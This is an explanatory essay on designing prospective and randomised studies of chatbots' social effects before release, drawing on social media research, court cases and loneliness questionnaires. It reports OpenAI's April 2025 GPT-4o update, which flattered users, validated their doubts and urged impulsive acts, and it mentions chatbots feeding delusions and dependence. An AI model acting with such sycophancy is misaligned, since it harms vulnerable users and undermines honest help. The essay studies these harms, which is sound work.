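# Prospective studies of the social effects of chatbots before wide release

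## What a prospective study is and which harms are at issue

Researchers plan a prospective study before the outcomes of interest have occurred, then measure people and follow them over time. Medical researchers use such studies to look for the harms of drugs. In the past few years, psychologists and some AI companies have begun using them to study how regular use of chatbots (conversational AI programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini) affects people's friendships, moods and mental health. How much anyone can learn before a chatbot reaches most of its users depends on the kind of harm and the design of the study.

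Suppose a company is about to give its chatbot a warmer voice and a long-term memory that lets it bring up in June what a user confided in March. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that a model that remembers details about its users makes a compelling product but may also foster dependence, and that a human-like voice could lead people to trust the model more than they should. During early tests of that model's voice mode, some users spoke to it as they might to a friend. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "This is our last day together".

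With a few thousand volunteers and a few weeks, the company could randomly assign who gets the new version, ask everyone about loneliness and time with friends before and after, and compare the two groups. It would then know whether the new version changes either one for the average volunteer over those weeks, unless the change is very small. It could not learn what happens to a marriage over three years. If the new voice caused delusions in one user in 100,000, the study would very probably include no one affected. If all the volunteers were adults who enjoy trying new software, the company would also still know little about how a lonely fourteen-year-old responds.

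OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company ran automated tests, had experts chat with the model, and ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The automated test results were good and users liked the update. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user), and it released the update over April 24 and 25. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts, and by April 28 OpenAI was withdrawing it.

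The A/B test was probably a sound comparison, but OpenAI measured ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use, all of which a flattering chatbot can improve. The company admitted in a statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, says more generally in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that it is easy to test whether people feel good just after a chat, but that this doesn't show whether chatbots are good for them over the long term.

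### The vocabulary of study design

A retrospective study starts after the outcomes have occurred, and the researchers reconstruct earlier events from records or memory. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes a retrospective study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had done them severe psychological harm. Logs like these can show in detail what a chatbot wrote while someone was getting worse, but not how often that happens, because nobody followed the people who had similar chats and came to no harm. Retrospective work is faster and cheaper, as *Prospective cohort studies and their contribution to public health end evidence-based medicine* notes, but the records may be incomplete or may put people in the wrong group.

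Researchers need to define exposure, the chatbot use under study, by product, version, amount, purpose and duration. "Uses ChatGPT" is too vague. JCOTS points out that the same chatbot can perform very differently in 2022 and in 2024, so findings from different years may not be comparable. Marketing also doesn't reliably show why people use a product. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product sold for companionship. The term "companion chatbot" therefore has to cover any chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, as well as those designed for these purposes.

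A chatbot's effect on a user's loneliness is the difference between how lonely she is after a year with it (Y1) and how lonely she would have been after the same year without it (Y0, the counterfactual). The effect on her is therefore Y1 − Y0. Nobody can observe both, which is why a UC Davis handout on Hernán and Robins's *Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, describes causal inference as a missing data problem. Researchers instead estimate the average effect over many people, and for that they need a comparison group that can stand in for the missing Y0.

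People who simply happen not to use chatbots make a bad stand-in. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of students who used a companion chatbot, 90% of whom were lonely, against 53% of comparable students. At face value the chatbot makes students lonelier by 37 percentage points. But lonely people have more reason to seek out a program that keeps them company. Suppose 95% of these users would have been lonely without it. Then the chatbot helped, by 5 points, and a pre-existing difference of 42 points hides the benefit. Suppose instead that 80% would have been lonely. Then it did 10 points of harm on top of a pre-existing difference of 27. The survey would look the same in both cases, since

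observed gap = average effect on users + difference that would have existed anyway

or, with E for the average over a group,

E[Y1 | users] − E[Y0 | non-users] = (E[Y1 | users] − E[Y0 | users]) + (E[Y0 | users] − E[Y0 | non-users]).

A survey can show only how chatbot users and non-users differ, not how much of that difference chatbots caused. If the two groups already differed before the users started using chatbots, the association between use and outcome can be misleading, a problem called confounding.

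Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. This makes it hard to interpret results such as the one in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), where users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The chatbots may have lowered their well-being, but people may also seek support when their lives are already going badly.

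Randomisation deals with this by assigning the chatbot at random. The two groups then start out alike, apart from chance differences, in loneliness, recent bereavements and everything the study didn't measure. These differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. UC Davis' *Randomized Experiments* calls such groups exchangeable, meaning that if the chatbot group had gone without the chatbot, its outcomes would have followed the same distribution as the other group's. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the feature in the opening example, comparing text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice among 981 people over four weeks.

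A study can be prospective without being randomised. In a cohort study, researchers follow a defined group and compare people by the exposure they chose. If the researchers measure use before the outcome, they know which came first, but *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* describes that order as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. For example, a break-up can lead someone to start using a chatbot and later leave them lonely, even if the chatbot had no effect.

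### Three kinds of harm

JCOTS lists six emotional and relational harms from the research literature, including dependence, shrinking social networks, delusions and encouragement of violence. Sorting harms by how common they are and how quickly they develop is cruder, but more useful for choosing a study design.

Common and mild harms include slightly more loneliness and slightly less time with other people. A single user might never notice them, but they would matter a good deal across a billion users. A study does not need millions of participants to detect them, because many people would show the effect. However, it must keep confounding very low, since even a small amount can be larger than the effect itself. Randomised trials are therefore best suited to studying harms of this kind.

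Some harms take years to develop. Someone who gets most of their practice in conversation from a chatbot that never takes offence may become worse at dealing with people who do. A partnership may suffer if one partner takes every worry to a chatbot, and a child may grow up with different expectations of friendship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) offers a hint that some effects build up over time. When people stopped using AI for the study, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference. But account length was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

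A study that takes years can lose many of its participants, and the product changes while the study runs. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and about a year later got answers from 439 of them, or 37%. According to a University of Cambridge summary of their paper in *Science*, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that technology products change daily or weekly and that research can be out of date before it is complete. Before a release, therefore, a company can study slow harms only through surrogate outcomes, which are early signs that stand in for the harm itself. Cancelled plans with friends in the first month might be one, if they predict harm in the fifth year.

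The rare and severe harms are delusions, self-harm and suicide. JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots within a year, and that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits as of November 2025. These counts can't be used to work out how often chatbots cause such harm, because reporters find only some of the cases and some of the people might have had a crisis anyway. A study of ordinary size is also unlikely to detect a very rare harm. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 each year, a year-long trial of 1,000 people would see 0.01 cases on average, while 1.2 billion users would have 12,000 cases a year. Cohort studies have much the same problem. *The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases*, on methods for studying the safety of medicines, describes them as unsuitable for rare and long-delayed outcomes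 because they would need so many subjects.

Benefits need the same tests as harms. A user who credits a chatbot with relieving their depression might have recovered without it, and a company that measured only harms could withhold something useful. In an experiment Dunn describes to the Association for Psychological Science, half the participants used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation with someone in their lives, and the rest talked to it about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Benefits can also fade. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions in which symptoms had improved after two months, but the improvement was negligible after three.

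Studies of chatbot users can easily miss effects on the people around them. Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot may have less time for a partner or child, who did not choose the product and will not appear in a survey of its customers. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier engagement was associated with less time spent with other people, but they asked only the users. Children can also come into contact with a chatbot through their parents. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) puts the share of Gemini users who speak to it aloud at 63%, and busy parents are especially likely to use voice for everyday tasks. To measure such effects, researchers would have to enrol couples or whole households and assign each household at random.

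### The scale of use, and what "before wide release" can mean

Chatbots in general have long been in wide release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. CTV News gives 900 million for late February. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (Rijo, 2026). These totals can't be added to get a number of people, because many people use both and OpenAI counts weekly users while Google counts monthly ones. In the United States, about half of adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited by JCOTS. About 14% of adults, or more than 35 million people, use them for companionship or emotional support.

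Researchers can still study the next release in advance, whether it is a new model, a new feature, or an extension to an age group or country that does not yet have the product. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that OpenAI first opened Dots, its always-on personal agents, to Pro and Business Premium customers. ChatGPT was nearly four years old by then, but almost all its users did not yet have an agent of this kind. A launch in steps leaves time to measure the effects if the steps are far enough apart, but the two days of April 2025 were too short.

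In a release of this sort, people who still have the old version make a natural comparison group. But comparing the warmer voice with the old one measures only the effect of the extra warmth, not the effect of having a chatbot at all. Small changes can also add up. Each change in OpenAI's April update had looked beneficial by itself, and each of several updates might add a little loneliness, too little for any one study to detect. A company could measure the total effect by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group of users on an old version through several updates.

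Withdrawing a chatbot that turns out badly after release can also hurt people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects users' reactions to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Many wrote in the language of mourning, and one reported being "in full grief mode". A company that discovers dependence only after a launch has to choose between leaving the dependence in place and taking away what people have come to depend on.

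### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can test a chatbot without human users by having a program play a distressed or deluded person and examining the chatbot's replies. Randomised trials assign people to use a chatbot or a particular version of it. In deactivation trials, researchers pay or require existing users to stop for a time. Cohort studies follow people who choose for themselves whether and how to use a chatbot, often for longer than a trial can last. In a staged release, a company gives the product to successive groups, and if the order is random, the release is also an experiment. For the rarest harms, there are reports from users, families and doctors, similar to those collected about drugs already in use, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Most of these methods are older than chatbots, and researchers have already applied several of them to social media, though mostly after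 billions of people had joined.

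## Why social media research produced evidence late

The evidence came late mainly because researchers started late, and because much of the data they needed was in archives or held by Facebook. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. According to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022), the share of American adults using social media grew from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019. One of the first large randomised trials of giving up Facebook began in the autumn of 2018 and lasted four weeks.

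### Surveys and the choice of analysis

Most of the early evidence came from surveys that compared heavy users of social media with light users, and confounding affects all such comparisons. The correlational studies cited in the review of the field in *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) date from 2016 to 2019.

A second problem was that results depended on how researchers analysed the surveys, as Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski showed in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). Researchers had to decide which questions measured well-being, which measured technology use, how to combine them, and which background differences to adjust for. In one of the three large surveys Orben and Przybylski used, there were hundreds of millions of defensible combinations of these choices. They ran tens of thousands of analyses on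 data from 355,358 teenagers in Britain and the United States and compared the results, a method called specification curve analysis. Depending on the choices, the correlation between technology use and well-being was negative, zero or positive. On average it was slightly negative, and the association between well-being and regularly eating potatoes was almost as negative. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06.

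The small average association doesn't show that social media is harmless. The measures of technology use included television and computer games, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and other critics objected that this hides a stronger association among girls who use social media heavily. A small average could also come from serious harm to a few teenagers and none to the rest. But the study does explain how, fifteen years after Facebook's launch, two teams could read the same survey and disagree about whether there was any harm.

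### Paying people to stop

Deactivation trials remove the confounding because they randomly assign who stops. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would want to give it up for four weeks. About 60% would do it for $102 or less. The researchers paid a randomly chosen part of this group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who stopped spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and reported higher well-being. Braghieri and colleagues put the difference in whether people had felt depressed in the past month at 0.09 SD.

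A much larger trial took place before the 2020 US presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid more than a quarter of these users to stay off the platform for six weeks (Reason magazine, 2025), while the control group stayed off for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD in the six-week Facebook group and by 0.041 SD in the six-week Instagram group. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In exploratory analyses, people over 35 accounted for most of the Facebook effect and women under 25 for most of the Instagram effect. Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, and the results came out more than four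 years after the election.

Facebook has no placebo, so people in these trials know whether they have stopped using it. Someone who believes that Facebook is bad for her may expect to feel better without it, and that expectation may influence her answers. This expectation effect is at the centre of a dispute over a trial that Meta never published.

School districts suing Meta and other platforms describe in court filings a 2020 study, code-named Project Mercury, on which Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.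 They also quote a staff researcher who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputes this account. In the reply that Legal Reader reproduces, he says that Mercury was a pilot designed to overcome expectation effects, and that the project ended because it failed to do so. Firstpost also reports his position that Meta stopped because the method was flawed, not because it feared the result.

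Stone's objection is sound, but it also applies to the two published trials, whose researchers released their results for others to weigh. Mercury's finding would not have been new in 2020, since the 2018 trial had been public for a year, but outsiders did not know that Meta's own scientists had found something similar. No jury has decided the matter for the school districts, because the first district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). More internal documents have since become public. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed staff who wanted to study teenagers' health and aimed to get academics to "disavow" Haidt.

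Most of this research covers rich Western countries. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics is now running a trial of reduced social media use in 23 countries, after pilots with 894 people in three of them. *Nature* accepted the paper, *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, in principle before the main data collection, which runs through 2026.

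### Facebook's college launch as a natural experiment

Deactivation trials show what happens when individuals leave a platform that the people around them still use. Braghieri and colleagues studied the arrival of a platform instead. Between 2004 and 2006, Facebook admitted American colleges in batches, partly because its servers could not handle everyone at once, and it checked users' college email addresses. Students joined almost immediately, and by September 2005 about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile. Over the same years, the American College Health Association surveyed students across the country about their mental health twice a year.

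A simple comparison of colleges with and without Facebook would have misled. The early colleges were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health before Facebook arrived. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (after − before, at colleges that got Facebook) − (after − before, at colleges whose access did not change)

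Suppose poor mental health rises by 0.15 SD at a college after it gets Facebook, and by 0.06 SD over the same months at a college that is still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 0.09 SD. Subtracting each college's starting point removes lasting differences between the colleges, and subtracting the waiting college's change removes the effect of whatever affected students everywhere, such as a bad job market. The method assumes that without Facebook the two colleges would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, but the researchers found no sign that mental health trends differed between the groups of colleges in the semesters before launch.

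In the preferred analysis of 359,827 survey responses, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD (standard error 0.033, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Other versions of the analysis found that it worsened the index by 0.077 to 0.137 SD. The researchers converted the effect to a standard depression questionnaire, where it equals a rise from 25 to about 27 depressed students in every hundred. The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and similar traits already put them at risk of mental illness. It was also greater than average among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus.

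The study has weaknesses. Only about 37% of the students approached answered the survey. It had no questions about Facebook use, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including those who never joined. *Social Media and Mental Health* also describes a version of Facebook that no longer exists. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friends but no content feed or general photo sharing.

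Economists could have done this analysis without an eighteen-year wait. Its last survey wave dates from spring 2008, and the researchers recovered most of the launch dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page. Everything they used was available in 2008, except a survey of about 500 students to check the mental health questions and some newer statistical checks.

| Study | Data from | Results public | Time since Facebook's launch |
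|---|---|---|---|
| Orben and Przybylski, survey correlations | 2007–2016 | January 2019 | 15 years |
| Allcott and colleagues, four weeks without Facebook | 2018 | January 2019 | 15 years |
| Braghieri and colleagues, college launch | 2000–2008 | November 2022 | nearly 19 years |
| Allcott and colleagues, six weeks without Facebook or Instagram | 2020 | 2025 | about 21 years |
| Project Mercury, one week without Facebook | 2020 | November 2025, in court filings | nearly 22 years |
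| CSMaP, trial in 23 countries | 2026 | not yet | more than 22 years |

### The dispute over population-level harm

Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch think the case is already strong enough to act on. According to NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, they separate the question of whether ordinary social media use is safe for adolescents from the question of whether the sudden spread of smartphones and social media in the early 2010s caused the rise in mental illness that began then. They conclude that social media is harming young people on a scale large enough to show up in whole populations. They also count testimony as evidence. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health.

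Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, disagreed with Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in a 2024 review in *Nature*. Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Studies that followed young people over time tended to suggest that those with existing mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. Przybylski is also doubtful. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, note that professional science organisations have reached different conclusions and recommendations on the question.

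Part of the disagreement is about what a randomised trial can measure. Observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while trials tend to find effects that are small, conflicting or absent, and literature reviews usually give the trials priority. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, where they treat social media as a complex system in which some effects arise only when many people use it together. A trial that asks a teenager to leave Instagram for a month can miss such effects, because the teenager's friends still plan their weekends there.

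Let Y(a, s) stand for a student's level of distress, where a is 1 if she uses the platform and 0 if she does not, and s is the share of her friends who use it. If 85% of them do, a deactivation trial estimates Y(1, 0.85) − Y(0, 0.85). The arrival of the platform changes her friends' behaviour too, so its full effect on her, if she joins, is

Y(1, 0.85) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0.85) − Y(0, 0.85)] + [Y(0, 0.85) − Y(0, 0)].

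The second bracket is the harm her friends' use would cause her even if she didn't use social media herself. A trial that removes one person at a time from social media can't detect this harm, however many people take part.

The college launch does include this collective effect, and it offers some evidence that the effect was modest in 2005. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened severe depression by 0.07 SD, close to the 0.09 SD from the 2018 deactivation trial. If friends' use had caused most of the harm, the launch should have had a clearly larger effect than the trial. The researchers urge caution about this comparison because the two studies differ in period, population and method.

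On Haidt and Rausch's first question, the trials and the launch study agree on the direction of the average effect, and all put it below 0.1 SD. But all three studied adults, and most of the dispute is about children. The historical question is harder to answer. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students from 2000 to 2019. They assume that the platform's effects stayed the same for fifteen years and did not accumulate. Their own results cast doubt on the second assumption, since the harm grew with longer exposure.

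### The verdict of March 2026

In March 2026, while researchers argued about average effects, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming one user, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. No ruling on the appeals had appeared by early December.

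A second trial in the same court ended without a verdict. Both teenage plaintiffs had settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). In August, Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), though Claims Journal puts the total at up to $18 billion. Thousands of other lawsuits continue.

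These outcomes may change how companies behave, but they add little to the scientific evidence. A jury can find that a product contributed substantially to one woman's suffering even if its average effect is close to zero, and a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing. The plaintiffs in the second trial, who were 16 and 18 by the time a court could compensate them, said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9.

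### Orben and Matias's proposals

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with another inquiry that came after the harm, a London coroner's investigation into the 2017 suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell. When the coroner found that depression and the negative effects of online content had led to her death, scientists were still debating whether such content harms people at all.

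Researchers describe a cycle that delays evidence. Companies change their products faster than researchers can study them and hold the data that researchers need, so studies come late or not at all. Companies can then cite the missing causal evidence as a reason not to change anything. ScienceBlog's *Science lags behind breakneck tech development* reports an allegation that some companies refuse to put serious money into safety research until they see causal evidence, but also decline to pay for the research that would produce it. By the time the evidence exists, the companies have moved on to another product, and the cycle starts again.

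The first remedy is to collect reports of harm in public registries. People could report what happened to them, and officials could note in existing records whether digital technology, including AI, played a role. *Harmful effects of digital tech*, from St John's College, Cambridge, gives mortality records and domestic violence databases as examples. Reporting would also give people something to do other than wait for more evidence. According to *Bad If True*, a Consumer Reports article on Matias's work, people who see a harm and hear only that more evidence is needed end up feeling unheard and angry.

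The second remedy Orben and Matias propose is to test ways of reducing a suspected harm while still gathering evidence that it exists. At present, designers and scientists often need causal proof of a harm before anyone lets them test a way to reduce it. If a chatbot's late-night conversations seem to be making some users lonelier, a company could give a random half of those users a version that ends conversations around midnight. If that half becomes less lonely than the other half, the company learns that the remedy works and has causal evidence that the late-night conversations were doing harm.

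The third is "minimum viable evidence", a lower and adjustable standard for deciding when to start testing remedies. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set the standard. The experts might sit as a "science court" that makes rapid assessments. The panel would ask for less evidence if a company obstructs independent research and is not open about its own safety tests. Orben and Matias also borrow an idea from green chemistry. According to the University of Cambridge, an independent body in that field ranks chemical products by potential harm to give manufacturers a reason to develop safer ones.

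A lower standard would certainly produce more false alarms, which is an obvious objection to it. Suppose that 20 of 100 suspected harms are real. A strict standard flags 10 of the real harms and 2 of the harmless cases, while a looser standard flags 16 of each. The looser standard finds 6 more real harms but raises 14 more false alarms, so half of its alarms are false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If B is the benefit of acting on a real harm and C is the cost of acting on a false one, then acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the harm is real satisfies

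p > C / (B + C).

For a small test of a midnight wind-down, B might be nine times C, and a probability of 10% would be enough. For withdrawing a popular chatbot from everyone, the two might be equal, and the probability would have to exceed 50%. Alarms under the looser standard in the example are real half the time, which is ample for the small test but just short of enough for the withdrawal, which can itself hurt people who depend on the product. Orben and Matias propose the looser standard for testing remedies, and it withstands the objection as long as legislators don't treat the same alarms as grounds for a ban.

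A panel would still have to choose which suspicions to test, perhaps under pressure to favor whichever harm is in the news. In the example, even an unexamined suspicion has a 20% chance of being right, so all 100 would qualify for a small test under the formula, more than researchers could run. The penalty for secrecy is also easier to defend as an incentive than as an inference about the results. A company may hide its research because the results are bad or because it expects others to distort them. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst gave the second reason to a Tennessee jury. The penalty still makes sense, because without it a company that does no research would not be held accountable.

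### Lessons for chatbot studies

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that the best way to prepare for the coming research on AI and young people is to correct the recurring faults of research on earlier technologies. The college study illustrates these faults well because it was almost impossible to do.

Braghieri and colleagues could study Facebook's effect on mental health because a survey had been asking students the same mental health questions since 2000, four years before Facebook existed. The College Health Association revised the survey heavily in 2008, so later answers are hard to compare with earlier ones. National health surveys should therefore add questions about chatbots before the next major release and keep the wording fixed for several years. They should also ask which product people use, how much and for what. The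 student survey didn't ask about Facebook, so Braghieri and colleagues couldn't tell users from non-users.

Companies should keep a dated record of which groups received which version and give researchers access to it. Facebook listed its newest colleges on its front page only until 2005, and the archived copies after that are too sparse to show when later colleges joined. Choosing the order of release at random rather than by prestige would remove the differences between early and late colleges that Braghieri and colleagues had to adjust for. If a product might change how friends treat one another, whole schools or friendship groups should receive it together, so that the study includes the effect of other people's use.

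A release also has to be slow enough for researchers to measure effects that take time to develop. Once every college had Facebook, no comparison group was left, so researchers using the most reliable methods could follow the effect for only two semesters, and it was still growing during that time. If a company suspects that a chatbot's memory feature will affect friendships after a year, it has to withhold the feature from some users for at least that long to find out.

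Trials in which people stop using a product should begin soon after its launch, include the age groups people are most worried about, and record what participants expect before they start. If only those who expected to feel better end up feeling better, that supports Stone's explanation. The researchers should register their analysis in advance, and the company should commit to publishing the result, whatever it is, before the first participant enrols. Meta made no such public commitment for Project Mercury, so it was free to stop after seeing the pilot.

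## Choosing outcomes and calculating how many people are needed

Researchers who register an analysis in advance have to decide what to measure and how many people to study before anyone enrols. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 included real users but did not measure any outcome that would have revealed sycophancy. A trial that measures loneliness well can also fail if it has too few participants to detect a harm that would affect millions of people.

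### What the questionnaires measure

No laboratory test can detect loneliness or dependence, so most studies rely on questionnaires. Fang and colleagues' trial of text and voice chatbots used four of the five questionnaires in this table. The fifth, the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), is a standard measure of depression.

| Questionnaire | Example | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, 8-question version | "I lack companionship" | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | Average, 1–4; higher is lonelier |
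| Lubben social network scale, 6 questions | Number of friends seen or heard from since last week | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | Average, 0–5; higher is more connected |
| PHQ-9, 9 questions | Feeling down, depressed or hopeless in the past two weeks | 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) | Sum, 0–27; 10 or more usually suggests at least moderate depression |
| Emotional dependence, 5 questions | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Average, 1–5 |
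| Problematic ChatGPT use, 11 questions | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Average, 1–5 |

In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), Daniel Russell tested the full 20-question UCLA scale on students, nurses, teachers and elderly people. People's answers to the different questions were highly consistent, and their scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.73. But none of these people had a modern chatbot. Someone who talks to one every evening might now agree that "I can find companionship when I want it", which lowers her loneliness score even if she has stopped seeing her friends. If she does feel less alone, the score measures her feelings accurately but doesn't show that she has lost contact with her friends. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of human contact, and should ask some participants whom they had in mind when they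 answered.

The Lubben scale measures contact only roughly. A person who replaces a weekly dinner with a weekly text message keeps the same score, because both count as having heard from a friend. A person who goes from eight friends to five also keeps the same score, because one answer covers both numbers. A diary of hours spent with other people would detect these changes.

The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression, including thoughts of death or self-harm, but not delusions. A man whose chatbot has persuaded him that he has made a historic discovery may feel elated and get a low score. Late nights with a chatbot can raise the score through the questions on sleep and tiredness, even if the user's mood is fine.

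The two dependence scales have a different weakness because most people score near the bottom. After a week of use, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the minimum. A few people with very high scores can account for most of a change in the average, so a study should also report how many people score high. People also cannot be dependent on a chatbot before using it. Fang and colleagues took their starting measurement after the first week and adjusted the final scores for it. If an engaging voice made people dependent within days, that adjustment would remove part of the effect.

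Researchers often shorten questionnaires to save time. *Measuring loneliness*, a comparison of the 3-question and 20-question UCLA scales, notes that few earlier studies had directly compared short and standard loneliness scales. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, chatbot use predicted more loneliness when measured with a single question, but it did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Researchers should name one main outcome in advance. If they test four independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

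### Recall error and reports from other people

All these questionnaires depend on memory, and people don't remember the past two weeks accurately. Random errors in recall make the scores noisier, so a study needs more participants. If 90% of the variation in scores is genuine, the study needs about 11% more people than it would with a perfect measure. If only 70% is genuine, it needs about 43% more.

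Adding participants doesn't correct errors that all go in one direction. If a flattering chatbot leads its users to remember their weeks as better than they were, a trial based on their recollections would show a benefit that never occurred.

Researchers can measure how much people use a chatbot from its logs, as Fang and colleagues did, instead of relying on participants' memory. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment for one person and a central source of emotional support for another.

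One question on the problematic use scale is whether people have concealed how much they use the chatbot from family, friends or therapists. Those who have may conceal it from researchers too. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that researchers had not yet checked measures of chatbot addiction against clinical descriptions or other people's assessments. A partner or close friend could report on visible things such as cancelled plans, shared meals and arguments, ideally without knowing which version of the chatbot the participant has. But the loneliest participants may have nobody to nominate, so reports would be missing for some of the people at greatest risk.

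Medical records don't rely on people's memory, but they are not fully objective. Stanford HAI (2025) told the US Food and Drug Administration that social and cultural influences strongly affect even hospital admissions and suicides, which makes them less objective outcomes than heart attacks.

### Attachment, addiction and surrogate outcomes

Psychologists disagree about whether an intense bond with a chatbot is an addiction, an attachment or neither. Addiction means losing control of use in a way that damages one's life, while attachment means seeking someone out for comfort and finding separation distressing, which is normal in a good marriage. Fang and colleagues adapted their emotional dependence questions from a scale about dependence on other people, so a high score could reflect either addiction or attachment.

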